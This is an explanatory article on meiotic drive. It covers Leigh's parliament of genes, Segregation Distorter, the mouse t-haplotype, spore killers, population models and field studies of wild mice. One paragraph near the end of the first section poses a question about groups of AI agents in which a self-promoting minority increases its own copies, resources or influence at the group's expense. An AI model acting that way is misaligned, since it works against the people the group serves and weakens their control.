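# Meiotic drive, fair meiosis and the parliament of genes

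## Fair transmission and the idea of a parliament of genes

Meiotic drive is the transmission of one version of a gene to more than half of a parent's offspring. In most sexual species a parent carries two copies of every gene and passes one to each of its young, and each copy usually has an equal chance of being passed on. A few genes are passed on more often, many of them because they destroy the sperm or spores that received the other copy. These genes can become common even while they lower the fertility or health of the organisms that carry them. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, trace the first report of meiotic drive to 1928, when Sergey Gershenson described an X chromosome in fruit flies that skewed the sex ratio towards daughters. Gershenson noted that a population with too few males might die out.

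Inheritance nevertheless remains fair for nearly every gene that anyone has examined, and in 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation. A gene that gains an advantage by harming the organism also lowers the prospects of almost all the other genes in it. Leigh argued that these other genes, being far more numerous, would usually stop it. He called them the "parliament of genes".

### How a parent passes on its genes

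Animals and plants keep most of their DNA in chromosomes, long molecules that come in pairs, with one of each pair from the mother and one from the father. A gene has a fixed place on its chromosome, called its locus, and often exists in several versions, called alleles. Geneticists write alleles as letters. If a gene has two alleles, D and d, an organism can be DD, Dd or dd. An organism with one copy of each, Dd, is called a heterozygote.

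Meiosis is the cell division that produces gametes (sperm and eggs), which contain only one chromosome of each pair. Okasha (2012) describes its stages in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*. The cell first copies every chromosome. The maternal and paternal members of each pair then line up side by side, break at matching points and swap stretches of DNA, a process called crossing over. The cell then divides twice, producing four cells, each with a single set of chromosomes. In fungi such as yeast, these cells become spores.

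Mendel's first law states that the two alleles of a heterozygote have equal chances of reaching any gamete. If a Dd parent mates with a dd parent, any D in the offspring must come from the Dd parent. Of 100 offspring, about 50 will carry D, and the number will be between 40 and 60 in about 96% of families this size. If 95 carry D instead, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and D is a driver unless most of the dd offspring died before the count. Its transmission share, m, is 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a fair allele. Theorists often use the drive strength, δ, which measures the excess over fair transmission and is defined by m = (1 + δ)/2. A fair allele has a δ of 0, an allele that reaches every offspring has a δ of 1, and D in this example has a δ of 0.9.

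Crossing over can put two alleles from the same parental chromosome into different gametes, and it does so more often the further apart they are. The recombination fraction, r, measures how often meiosis separates two loci. It is 0 for loci that are never separated and 1/2 for loci on different chromosomes, which a parent passes on independently. Loci are linked if their alleles tend to be inherited together and unlinked if they are inherited independently. Linkage determines which other alleles benefit from a driver's extra transmission. In the family with 95 D offspring, an allele right beside D on the same chromosome also reaches about 95 of the young, while a single copy of an allele on another chromosome still reaches about 50.

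### Genes that beat the odds

A driver is an allele or a block of neighbouring genes that gets into more than half of the offspring of a parent carrying one copy of it. Drive makes no difference in a parent with two copies, because all of its offspring inherit one anyway. Known drivers work in three main ways, through quite different molecular mechanisms.

Some meiotic drivers enter the egg more than half the time. Female meiosis in animals and plants typically yields one egg and smaller cells that leave no descendants (in animals, the polar bodies), so a chromosome that does this has an advantage over its partner. Marcus Rhoades described a case in maize in the 1940s. Drivers in males more often disable sperm. The best-studied example, Segregation Distorter (SD) in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, ruins the sperm that received the other chromosome. Spore killers in fungi destroy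 the spores that did not inherit them. *Atypical meiosis can be adaptive in outcrossed Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, a study of drivers in fission yeast, puts the upper limit of a driver's transmission at 100% of the gametes.

Biologists commonly use "meiotic drive" loosely, for every kind of driver. De Villena (2001), in *Nonrandom segregation during meiosis*, points out that most reports of unequal transmission concern systems like SD, in which meiosis distributes the chromosomes evenly and the imbalance arises afterwards.

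According to American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene*, males with SD father only half as many young as normal males, their embryos die no more often than usual, and the vast majority of their working sperm carry SD. If a fair heterozygote had 100 working sperm, 50 of each type, the SD male would have about 50 with SD and hardly any without. SD has made no extra copies of itself, but its share has risen because few sperm with the other chromosome still work, and evolution at a locus consists of changes in such shares.

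Okasha gives an example of how a gene can spread this way while harming its carriers. Suppose that dd organisms produce ten successful gametes, Dd organisms nine and DD organisms eight, and that six of the nine gametes from a Dd organism carry D. While D is rare, nearly every copy of it is in a Dd organism and leaves six copies. Nearly every copy of d is in a dd organism, where two copies share ten gametes and so leave five each. D therefore spreads, even though organisms that carry it are less fertile than those that don't.

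Genomes do not appear to be full of drivers, even though any mutation that could drive would have an advantage. Veller (2022) notes in *Mendel's First Law* that the law holds at most loci in most of the sexual species that geneticists have studied. Crow (1991), in *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact*, remarked that people ordinarily take the exact ratio for granted, even though many genes are known to break it.

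Fair ratios today are poor evidence that drivers were rare in the past. Once a driver reaches fixation, every member of the population carries only that allele, so there are no heterozygotes in which to detect drive. Okasha says that nobody knows how often this has happened. Ågren and Clark add that crosses between populations can expose drivers that neither population shows on its own. Veller quotes a suggestion by the biologist Bell that most genomes might be saturated with distorting alleles so evenly matched that the ratios are fair. But new drivers should keep arising by mutation, so we still need to explain why geneticists seldom observe one distorting transmission.

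### Leigh's answer

In Leigh's explanation, a driver benefits itself and any alleles linked closely enough to be inherited with it, but harms every gene in the organism by harming the organism itself. An allele on another chromosome gets into half of the offspring with or without the driver, but with the driver those offspring are fewer or weaker. Selection should therefore favour a suppressor on another chromosome, an allele that moves transmission at the driver's locus back towards one half.

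Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, summarise the original argument that the other genes share an interest in suppressing a gene that distorts transmission, and are likely to win because they far outnumber it. The metaphor comes from Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, according to a post that accompanies the paper. Leigh supported it by showing mathematically that selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter, which is a gene that gains by biasing the proportion of sons and daughters. This result makes the common interest plausible, but it does not establish that the more numerous genes win, because that claim is about whole genomes and needs models of them.

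In a 1977 paper, Leigh called the two sides "cabals of a few conspiring for their own 'selfish profit'" (in words quoted by Okasha) and the commonwealth. A cabal is the set of loci that gain from a particular distortion, and the commonwealth is the rest of the genome, which loses by it. The same locus may belong to the cabal when the driver is nearby on the same chromosome and to the commonwealth when the driver is on another chromosome. Linked loci are hard to assign to either side, because an allele on the same chromosome as D gains from the drive while an allele on the partner chromosome loses. They are a small part of the genome in a species with many chromosomes. With ten pairs of equal size, for example, nine-tenths of the genome is unlinked to any given driver.

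Leigh's argument explains resistance only to drivers that harm the organism. If a driver does no harm, unlinked loci lose nothing by it, and the argument gives no reason to expect suppressors to evolve at those loci.

Where transmission is fair, the conflict largely disappears. If no chromosome can get into more gametes than its partner, a chromosome can leave more copies only if the whole organism leaves more offspring. Frank (2003), in *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, credits Leigh with perhaps the first account of this kind in biology. Leigh returned to the subject in a chapter of Keller (1999), *Levels of Selection in Evolution*, calling meiosis at most loci "one of the fairest lotteries known to art or nature". The idea has been influential. Crow, whom Veller quotes, believed the parliament was "mainly responsible for keeping the Mendelian system honest".

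### Votes and selection

A cell has no equivalent of a parliamentary vote, in which members consider a proposal and the majority's decision binds everyone, including those who opposed it. A driver may disadvantage thousands of loci, but nearly all of them have no effect on it.

Suppose a mutation on a different chromosome from the driver, D, produces a new allele, M, that blocks it. A Dd parent with M passes D to half of its young instead of nearly all of them. M also reaches half of the young, as it would if it did not block D. But these young are less likely to inherit the harmful D than the young of Dd parents without M, so M is found, on average, in slightly healthier organisms than the ordinary allele at its locus. Those organisms leave more descendants, and M becomes more common. In a 1999 chapter, Leigh likewise explains that a suppressor spares some of its carriers' descendants a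 defect they would otherwise have inherited.

A single suppressor allele can be enough to restore fair transmission. In Veller's mathematical model, the only suppressor does so in every organism that carries it, without help from any other locus. Even if a driver disadvantages ten thousand loci, they have no effect on it unless at least one of them produces a suppressor.

The size of the majority matters because more loci mean more places where a suppressing mutation might occur, and so a shorter wait for one that succeeds. The wait can still be long, because most new suppressors are lost by chance while they are rare, when a carrier dies young or happens to pass on the other allele. For one weak driver that Veller examined, with a δ of 0.05, the formula gives a new suppressor on another chromosome about one chance in 400 of establishing itself. With many loci, new suppressors keep arising,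 so one can eventually become established despite these odds. But the wait depends on how many loci could produce a mutation that interferes with the driver, and this may be far fewer than the number that would benefit from its suppression.

Biologists still speak of the "interests" of genes, and the shorthand is harmless if one remembers what it stands for. Okasha says an allele "prefers" an outcome if natural selection would lead it to bring that outcome about, supposing it could influence the matter. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* cites Richard Dawkins, who popularised this way of talking in *The Selfish Gene* and warned readers there against thinking of genes as conscious agents. The specific risk with the parliament metaphor is that it suggests genes with a common interest will look for a remedy, as people might, when that interest does nothing to make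 the right mutation appear.

A similar question arises for AI agents, which people now run in groups. Could a majority of aligned agents, which pursue the goals the group exists to serve, neutralise a minority of self-promoting agents, which increase their own copies, resources or influence at the expense of the group's task? When a majority of genes prevails, it does so through mutation and selection, so the answer depends largely on what could serve the same function in a group of agents.

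## How driving genes disable or outrun their rivals

Developing sperm share much of their contents. In the fruit fly, they mature in groups of 64 joined by bridges of cytoplasm, and in a male with one copy of a driver, about half the cells in each group carry it. A harmful protein from the driver can reach all 64 cells, so it would also damage the sperm that carry the driver unless something protected them. Segregation Distorter (SD) chromosomes in fruit flies lack the DNA sequence that makes sperm vulnerable, while the t-haplotype, a driver in house mice, gives the sperm that carry it a partial remedy.

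### Segregation Distorter: sperm that cannot pack their DNA

SD, first described in 1959, is a variant of the fruit fly's second chromosome. In a suitable genetic background, a male with one SD chromosome passes it to 95 to 100% of his offspring (Herbette, Wei and colleagues, 2021, *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination in the Segregation Distorter meiotic drive system*). Two loci on either side of the chromosome's middle cause most of this bias. The driver, *Sd-RanGAP*, is an incomplete duplicate of an ordinary gene, *RanGAP*. The target, *Responder* (*Rsp*), is a satellite, a short DNA sequence repeated many times in a row. Each *Rsp* repeat is about 120 base pairs, or DNA letters, long.

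The enzyme encoded by *RanGAP* normally works just outside the cell nucleus, where it helps proteins and some RNAs enter. The duplicate gene produces a shortened enzyme that still functions. According to *Functional Significance of Satellite DNAs*, it lacks 234 amino acids, including the signal for exporting it from the nucleus, so it builds up inside.

Whether this harms a sperm depends on how many *Rsp* repeats its second chromosome contains. Only chromosomes with more than about 100 repeats are vulnerable (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025, *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter in a natural population*), and those with more than 2,000 almost never reach the offspring of an SD male. SD chromosomes have about 20, so their sperm survive the same enzyme, as do sperm carrying an ordinary chromosome with few repeats. Chang and colleagues tested 90 fly strains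 from North Carolina against a strong SD chromosome and found two that appeared to have very short *Rsp* arrays. In SD males with a second chromosome from either strain, SD's transmission share, m, was below 0.56.

The damage becomes visible as the sperm mature. In most cells, DNA winds around proteins called histones. A maturing sperm replaces nearly all of its histones with protamines, proteins that pack the DNA far more tightly. The nucleus becomes needle-shaped and, according to *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, shrinks to about a hundredth of the volume of the nucleus in an ordinary non-dividing cell. In SD males, the nuclei that received a sensitive chromosome don't complete this change properly.

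Herbette and colleagues followed the process with a fluorescent protamine and an antibody that binds DNA only where the packing is loose. They first paired an SD chromosome called SD-5 with an ordinary chromosome that had roughly 2,800 to 3,800 *Rsp* repeats. About half the nuclei in each group took up too little protamine, stayed loosely packed and lost their shape. The testis removed them as each sperm acquired its own membrane. Only about 2% of the sperm that reached storage were badly packed.

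A second pairing, of an SD chromosome called SD-Mad with a partner that had about 1,000 repeats, gave almost the same transmission (m = 0.998), but this time about 39% of the stored sperm were badly packed. Most of these had the normal needle shape, yet they must have been almost unable to fertilise eggs, since nearly all the offspring inherited SD. When the researchers swapped the partners, the outcome depended on the number of repeats on the ordinary chromosome. Three more fly strains fitted the same pattern, with a threshold above 1,300 repeats and probably near 2,000. Herbette and colleagues suggest that the testis has a quality check that removes only the worst-packed sperm.

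Nobody has established how a misplaced enzyme leads to badly packed DNA. *A Protamine Knockdown* proposes that it disrupts the import of proteins into the nucleus, so the DNA lacks the protamines needed to pack it. In support, reducing protamines biases transmission even in flies without *Sd-RanGAP*, provided they have the other parts of the SD system. *Defective transcription of AAGAG satellite DNA causes sex-ratio meiotic drive in Drosophila* (2026) suggests that the excluded proteins are ones that prepare the *Rsp* repeats for packing, which would explain more directly why the number of repeats matters.

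Newer evidence points to a role for RNA. Cells copy the *Rsp* repeats into RNA and cut it into short pieces, which may help to organise the packing of the repeats. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that males with SD-Mad had only about half the usual amount of these short RNAs. When the researchers deleted *Sd-RanGAP* from the chromosome, RNA levels recovered, and m fell to 0.54. Without the driver, therefore, the rest of the SD-Mad chromosome has little effect on transmission.

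The researchers then increased the *Rsp* RNA to see whether this would rescue the rival sperm. Removing a protein called Kipferl roughly doubled the RNA and lowered SD-Mad's m from about 0.975 to about 0.815, but it also increased RNA from other satellites. For a more specific test, they inserted three extra *Rsp* repeats into a part of the genome that already produces many small RNAs. This also weakened SD-Mad, but only after they removed a marker gene from the insertion. SD-5, by contrast, did not reduce the *Rsp* RNA, and the inserted repeats had no effect on its transmission. The two chromosomes have the same driver and target but seem to disable sperm by partly different routes, so a mutation that blocks one may fail against the other.

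### The t-haplotype: sperm that swim without getting anywhere

The t-haplotype is a variant of a region of mouse chromosome 17, about 40 million DNA letters long, that mice almost always inherit as a single block. A male with one copy produces equal numbers of t-carrying and ordinary sperm. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes how the ordinary sperm move vigorously but make little forward progress, so the t-carrying sperm reach the eggs first. As a result, 90 to 100% of his offspring inherit the t-haplotype, according to Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. Females with one copy pass it to about half their offspring, as *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* notes.

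A sperm's tail works properly only if the enzyme SMOK (sperm motility kinase) is active to the right degree. The t-haplotype contains several loci, called distorters, that together make SMOK too active. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* (Charron, Willert and colleagues, 2019) lists four distorter genes, *Tagap*, *Fgd2*, *Nme3* and *Tiam2*, whose products regulate the signals that control SMOK. According to the paper, the t-haplotype's versions of these genes strengthen a pathway that activates SMOK and weaken another that inhibits it. Cells start making the distorter proteins before meiosis, when every cell still contains both chromosomes, which may be why the proteins impair all the sperm.

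Another locus on the t-haplotype, the responder, encodes an altered form of SMOK that interferes with the normal enzyme and so reduces the excess activity. The t-carrying sperm make this protein late in their development, and it does not spread through the bridges to their neighbours. The excess activity is therefore partly corrected in the t-carrying sperm but not in the ordinary sperm. However, a male with two copies of the t-haplotype is sterile because the distorters overwhelm the responder in every sperm.

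Charron and colleagues studied *Tiam2* in mice with a partial t-haplotype, which lacks some of the distorters. When they disabled the copy of *Tiam2* on the ordinary chromosome, the share of offspring that inherited the partial t-haplotype fell from 78% to 57%, so the ordinary chromosome's own gene had evidently been contributing to the damage. *Tiam2* produces a long protein and a short one, with opposite effects. Extra copies of the long version lowered transmission in two lines of mice, from 41% to 32% and from 29% to 22%. Extra copies of the short version raised it from 39% to 51%, but only in mice with the ordinary chromosome's copy disabled. The t-haplotype produces more of the short version, and no mutation in the protein itself seems to have been necessary.

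The experiments on the long version used a partial t-haplotype with only two of the distorter loci, and even unmodified males passed it to fewer than half of their young. A likely reason is that the responder reduces SMOK's activity whether or not that activity is excessive. When the distorters are too weak, the responder would then handicap the sperm that carry it.

Other genes on the t-haplotype may add smaller amounts of drive. In *Acquisition of ampliconic sequences marks a selfish mouse t-haplotype*, Swanepoel, Wang and colleagues (2026) found eight large blocks of nearly identical repeated DNA on the haplotype, many containing genes active in developing sperm. When they deleted one block of about 1.8 million letters, m fell from 0.975 to 0.951. That result is based on seven males and is barely statistically significant. A comparison with males from a different genetic background showed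 no clear effect, so the block adds at most a small amount of drive.

### Killers made of one gene, and a pull towards the egg

Some spore killers in fungi, such as the *wtf* genes of fission yeast, encode both a poison and its antidote in a single gene. The cell can start copying such a gene into RNA at either of two points. The shorter RNA encodes the poison and the longer one the antidote, and the two share most of their sequence. All four spores from a meiosis receive the poison, but the antidote is concentrated in the spores that inherit the gene. There it carries the poison into the vacuole, a storage compartment where the poison does no harm.

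In *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver*, Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders (2018) inserted one of these genes, *wtf13*, into a yeast strain in which it could drive. In cells with a single copy, 97% of the surviving spores inherited it. When they applied a dye that enters only dead spores, 86% of 58 sets of four spores contained two live and two dead, as expected if the gene kills every spore without it. The researchers also mutated one or the other of the gene's two starting points to make versions that produced only the poison or only the antidote, and this confirmed that the two functions are separable.

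The *Spok* genes of *Podospora*, a genus of filamentous fungi, work in a similar way, with a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that carry the gene. Presgraves and colleagues report that two of them, *Spok3* and *Spok4*, lie within a giant transposon, a stretch of DNA that can move around the genome. Biologists have found this transposon in at least four places in the genome of one species. A driver that encodes both toxin and antidote in one gene can work in a new location without the genes that were next to it before.

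The driver that Marcus Rhoades described in maize, abnormal chromosome 10 (Ab10), acts in female meiosis without destroying its rival. It has large blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, and genes for two kinesins, motor proteins that move along the fibres separating the chromosomes. Crossing over with the ordinary chromosome 10 can leave a chromosome with knobs on only one of its two copies. In the second division of meiosis, the kinesins attach to the knobs and pull the knobbed copy quickly towards the end of the cell, which makes it more likely to enter the egg. Plants with one Ab10 chromosome pass it to about 70 to 83% of their offspring.

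### Why the parts of a driver have to stay together

SD and the t-haplotype need a particular combination of alleles at separate loci, and crossing over can break it up. In a female fly with one SD chromosome and one ordinary, sensitive one, crossing over between *Sd-RanGAP* and *Rsp* produces one chromosome with both the driver and a long array of repeats, and another with neither. The table shows what each combination does in a son whose other second chromosome is ordinary and sensitive.

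| Driver locus | *Rsp* repeats on the same chromosome | Result in the son |
|---|---|---|
| *Sd-RanGAP* present | Few | Sperm with the other chromosome fail, and nearly all offspring inherit this one |
| *Sd-RanGAP* present | Many | Both kinds of sperm fail |
| *Sd-RanGAP* absent | Few | Fair transmission, and the chromosome is resistant to SD |
| *Sd-RanGAP* absent | Many | Fair transmission, and the chromosome is vulnerable to SD |

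Geneticists call a chromosome that carries both a killer and a sensitive target a suicide chromosome. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* gives the risk of forming one as the reason sperm killers typically lie in regions with little or no recombination. If the recombination fraction between the two SD loci were 0.05, a female with one driving chromosome and one sensitive chromosome would pass on the sensitive target in one in twenty of the eggs that received *Sd-RanGAP*. The driver would lose that fraction of its copies each time it passed through such a female. The loci actually lie close to the centre of the chromosome, where crossing over is rare. Recombination is much less likely to separate the poison and antidote of a *wtf* gene, because they share most of the same DNA.

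Geneticists have found at least three enhancers, alleles that make a driver stronger, on SD chromosomes. They are called *E(SD)*, *M(SD)* and *St(SD)*, and drive weakens if any of them is lost. An enhancer on the SD chromosome is also passed on more often, while one on another chromosome would be harmed by drive without this benefit, so selection would tend to remove it. The group of cooperating genes that Leigh called a cabal can therefore gain new members only from genes close to the driver.

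Inversions enlarge the region that is inherited along with a driver. An inversion is a stretch of chromosome that has broken out, turned round and rejoined. In an organism with one inverted and one normal version, crossing over within the stretch rarely produces a usable gamete, so the alleles inside it stay together. Inversions often reduce the fertility of these heterozygotes, so selection would normally act against a new one. But an inversion that binds a driver to its insensitive target or its enhancers can spread along with the driver. Presgraves and colleagues point out that drivers in maize, fruit flies, mice and the fungus *Neurospora* have all acquired inversions. Geneticists usually locate a gene by observing how often crossing over separates it from others, which inversions make difficult, so nobody has identified the SD enhancers at the molecular level.

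The inversions in the t-haplotype hold hundreds of genes together. In *De novo assembly of the selfish t supergene reveals a deleterious evolutionary trajectory*, Runge, Ullrich and Lindholm (2024) identified 749 genes in the region, most of which probably have nothing to do with drive. They described four large inversions, the number geneticists had accepted for decades. Swanepoel and colleagues have since produced a more complete sequence from stem cells with two copies of the t-haplotype. They confirmed the four inversions and found a fifth, which overlaps one of the others. The t-haplotype still crosses over with the ordinary chromosome in an estimated one in 500 to 1,000 offspring, producing the partial t-haplotypes that researchers use to study the separate loci.

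Comparison with related mouse species showed that two of the five inversions, including the newly discovered one, occurred in the ordinary chromosome's lineage, while the t-haplotype kept the older arrangement in those stretches. These two inversions are the oldest of the five, and the gene families that include the responder and one of the distorters lie at their edges. Swanepoel and colleagues therefore suggest that drive may have begun in the ordinary chromosome's lineage, and that the t-haplotype later acquired inversions and repeated genes of its own that countered it. The order of the inversions is well supported, but the early history of drive is speculation because the researchers could not measure transmission in animals that lived some three million years ago.

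### Harmful mutations in the locked region

Harmful mutations are hard to remove without crossing over. Normally, crossing over can separate a harmful mutation from the useful alleles around it, so selection can eliminate the mutation and keep those alleles. On a driver's inverted haplotype, the mutation stays with the driver. Selection can then act only on the whole block, whose transmission advantage can outweigh considerable harm.

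Runge and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing two t-haplotypes from different wild strains of mice. The t-haplotypes differed less between the strains than the rest of chromosome 17 did. But their differences were about three to four times as likely to be ones predicted to alter a gene's function, according to software that makes these predictions from the DNA sequence. The t region had about 1.7 such differences per 100,000 letters of DNA, compared with 1.0 elsewhere on the chromosome. The researchers did not measure what each mutation does to a mouse.

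Larger changes in the DNA also suggest decay. Swanepoel and colleagues found that their t-haplotype has about 11.7 million more letters of repetitive DNA than the matching region of the ordinary chromosome, and that about 3.8 million letters of non-repetitive sequence have disappeared or changed almost beyond recognition. Part of the increase is in blocks that contain known or suspected drive genes, so it isn't all decay. *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver* also reports an excess of protein-changing mutations on the t-haplotype, which rare crossing over has partly repaired.

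Many t-haplotypes have accumulated a mutation that kills embryos with two copies, while a mouse with a single copy survives because the ordinary chromosome supplies a working version of the gene. SD chromosomes and the *Neurospora* killer *Spore killer-2* also have an excess of harmful mutations, according to Presgraves and colleagues. They add that this makes it hard to measure how much drive itself harms an organism, because one that does badly with a driver may be suffering from the drive or from a mutation linked to the driver.

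## How far a harmful driver spreads

How common a driver becomes depends on how strongly it drives, how much harm it does, and whether one copy is enough to cause that harm.

In Okasha's example, D spreads while it is rare because each D leaves six copies, while each d leaves five. Once D is common, most copies of it are in DD organisms, which produce eight gametes, so each copy leaves four. Most copies of d are then in Dd organisms and leave only three. With random mating, D leaves one more copy than d on average at every frequency, so it goes to fixation. Every organism then produces eight gametes instead of the original ten.

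### When one copy does the harm

Suppose that organisms with one or two copies of D leave a fraction c fewer offspring than dd organisms. D reaches (1 + δ)/2 of a heterozygote's young, compared with 1/2 for a fair allele, but the heterozygote has only 1 − c times as many young. While D is rare, its copies therefore multiply by (1 − c)(1 + δ) each generation, relative to those of d. This is greater than 1 if

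c < δ(1 − c),

which is the condition that Scott and West derive. The left side is the loss from having fewer offspring, and the right side is the gain from reaching more of those that remain.

With a δ of 0.5, D is passed to 75% of a heterozygote's offspring and can spread if it reduces fitness by less than a third. Total drive raises that limit only to a half. Most known drivers work in one sex, and Veller points out that their average δ across both sexes therefore cannot exceed 0.5. So a driver that works only in males but harms both sexes equally can't spread if it reduces fitness by more than a third, even if males pass it to all their offspring.

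Within these limits, a harmful driver can spread quickly. With a δ of 0.5 and a fitness reduction of 0.2, its frequency grows by 20% a generation while it is rare, so it would go from one chromosome in 10,000 to one in ten in about 38 generations.

Scott and West also show that a driver of this kind always reaches fixation once it has begun to spread. When D is common, nearly every organism suffers the fitness loss, including those that carry a copy of d. The loss then no longer gives d an advantage, while drive still favours D. The population's mean fitness falls to 1 − c, which is 20% below its starting point in this example.

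### When only two copies do the harm

Many drivers do most of their harm in organisms with two copies, often because recessive mutations build up around the driver. In Veller's model, Dd and dd organisms are equally fit, and DD organisms have a fitness of 1 − s. While D is rare, almost no organism has two copies, so D can invade however large s is.

The cost grows as D becomes more common. Let p be the frequency of D, and count a copy of d in a dd organism as leaving one copy. The average copy of D then leaves δ − ps more copies than the average copy of d. Drive contributes the δ. The other term is the chance that a copy of D shares its organism with a second one, multiplied by the harm that follows. If δ is less than s, the difference falls to zero at

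p = δ/s,

and D stays at that frequency. If δ is greater than s, the difference is always positive and D goes to fixation.

In one of Veller's examples, s is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so D settles at a frequency of 0.5. A quarter of the organisms are then DD, and each loses a tenth of its fitness, so the population's mean fitness is 0.975. In general, mean fitness is 1 − δ²/s, so a more harmful driver does less damage to the population, because it stays rarer. If s were 0.5 and δ stayed at 0.05, D would settle at 0.1 and mean fitness would be 0.995.

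### How common the t-haplotype should be

Many t-haplotypes drive only in males and kill every embryo with two copies. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) starts from a 1957 model of this situation. The model assumes a very large population, random mating and no harm from a single copy.

Let H be the share of adults, in each sex, that carry one copy. Carrier males pass it to a fraction m of their young, so a fraction Hm of embryos receive it from their father. Carrier females pass it on fairly, so H/2 receive it from their mother. A fraction H²m/2 of embryos receive it from both and die, and a fraction H(m + 1/2 − Hm) receive exactly one copy. At equilibrium, carriers make up the same share of the survivors as they did of the parents:

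H(m + 1/2 − Hm) / (1 − H²m/2) = H.

This simplifies to (1 − H)² = (1 − m)/m, and therefore

H = 1 − √((1 − m)/m).

If m is 0.9, two-thirds of adults should be carriers. Of every 30 embryos, 6 have two copies of the driver and die, 16 have one copy and 8 have none, so 16 of the 24 survivors are carriers, the same proportion as among their parents. The table gives the results for other values of m.

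| Transmission share in males (m) | Adults that carry one copy | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 40% |

Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, found that the deaths cut litters from about seven pups to four when both parents carried the t-haplotype. But wild mice carry it far less often than the formula predicts. Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness Effects of a Selfish Gene (the Mus t Complex) Are Revealed*, cite two large DNA surveys, which found carriers among 6.2% of 3,263 mice from 63 populations on three continents and 12% of 1,068 Danish mice. Older estimates were nearer 25%, but they came from breeding tests on only a handful of mice per population. Estimates for wild populations generally lie between 0 and about 30%.

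Weaker drive in the wild could explain the gap only if m were about 0.56, the value at which the formula gives 12% of adults as carriers. But geneticists have found hardly any suppressors of the t-haplotype in wild mice, and wild males still pass it to about 90% of their young. Lenington and Heisler (1991), in *Behavioral reduction of the transmission of deleterious t-haplotypes by wild mice*, found that males transmitted it considerably less often when they mated with a female that had just given birth. But when Carroll and colleagues looked for a reduction in large enclosures where mice bred freely, they measured an m of 0.86, almost the same as the 0.88 in their breeding cages. The gap must therefore come mainly from what happens to the carriers.

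### Why so few wild mice carry it

The best-studied population lives in a barn near Zurich. Researchers founded it in 2002 with 12 mice from nearby farms, 4 of which carried the t-haplotype. The mice have food, water and nest boxes and can leave through gaps in the walls. Researchers take a DNA sample from nearly every pup at 13 days old to identify its parents and check whether it carries the t-haplotype.

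Carriers became rarer almost from the start. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) covers four and a half years of births between 2006 and 2010. Only 11.8% of the 3,126 newborns were carriers, although the formula predicts about 66%.

Polyandry, the mating of one female with several males, was common in the barn. Of 682 litters, 47% had more than one father. After allowing for females that mated with several males but had all their pups by one of them, the researchers estimated that 61% of litters followed multiple mating. Carrier males did as well as others when they had no competition, but their success fell more than other males' did as the number of rivals rose.

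A carrier male disables about half his own sperm, so he should father about a third of the young when competing with an ordinary male. In laboratory trials carriers fathered only about 11%, so the t-haplotype must also handicap the sperm that carry it. In the 2011 model, if carriers merely had fewer working sperm, the proportion of carriers would fall by only about a fifth even if every female mated with more than one male. With the measured handicap, however, the 2020 model predicts that the t-haplotype will disappear once multiple mating exceeds 58%.

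The barn was just above that threshold, and the t-haplotype eventually died out there. The agreement is inexact, because the uncertainty range for the threshold is 52 to 74%, and the researchers used the sperm handicap itself to estimate how much multiple mating they had missed. The steep threshold may still explain why carriers are fairly common in some populations and absent from others. Carriers are at the greatest disadvantage when they are rare, because almost all their rivals are then ordinary males.

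Multiple mating limits the driver much as a suppressor would, but there is no sign that it evolved for that purpose in these mice. Manser and colleagues found almost no inherited variation in how often females mated with several males, and females that did so left no more young than other females. However, matings between two carriers were rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

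Carroll and colleagues reached a different explanation by studying mice from Florida. They put 234 founders into ten large enclosures, watched them for ten months and genotyped 1,969 of their young. In a single generation, the t-haplotype fell from 15.5% to 9.4% of the copies of its chromosome. It had risen from 9.7% to 15.3% over the two preceding generations, when the same stock bred in cages, where males did not have to compete.

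In the enclosures, ordinary males were twice as likely to be dominant as subordinate, while carrier males were twice as likely to be subordinate as dominant. Dominant males fathered 82% of the young whose parents the researchers identified. Carrier females also had fewer young than other females. Sperm competition had no detectable effect, but only 19 litters had both a carrier and an ordinary father. These mice also had a different t-haplotype, one that makes males with two copies sterile instead of killing embryos. In the Zurich barn, carrier males survived as well as other males and carrier females lived longer than other females, so the harm from carrying a t-haplotype evidently varies.

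Carriers may also be scarce in a population because they leave it. In an earlier study of the barn, young carriers were 48% more likely to emigrate than other young mice. Runge and Lindholm (2021) tested this in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, using 136 laboratory-bred descendants of the barn mice. They put groups of 8 or 16, half of them carriers, in outdoor enclosures that the mice could leave only by swimming across a water barrier. Of the 24 that left, 16 were carriers. The difference was only just statistically significant, and crowding did not clearly increase it, although the earlier study had suggested it would.

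Emigration lowers the t-haplotype's frequency in the population that carriers leave but raises it where they settle, so emigration can't explain why carriers are scarce everywhere. It may help explain how the t-haplotype survives, because a carrier that reaches a sparse population, where fewer females mate with several males, has a good chance of passing the haplotype on.

An older explanation relies on chance. House mice often live in breeding groups of about ten, in which a dominant male keeps intruders out. Bennett's *Population Genetics of T/t Complex Mutations* describes computer simulations by Lewontin and Dunn in which a population of ten males and ten females behaved almost like an infinite one. Groups of about eight, however, were virtually certain to lose the t-haplotype eventually, when by chance no carrier left young that carried it. A single immigrant male could then reintroduce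 it.

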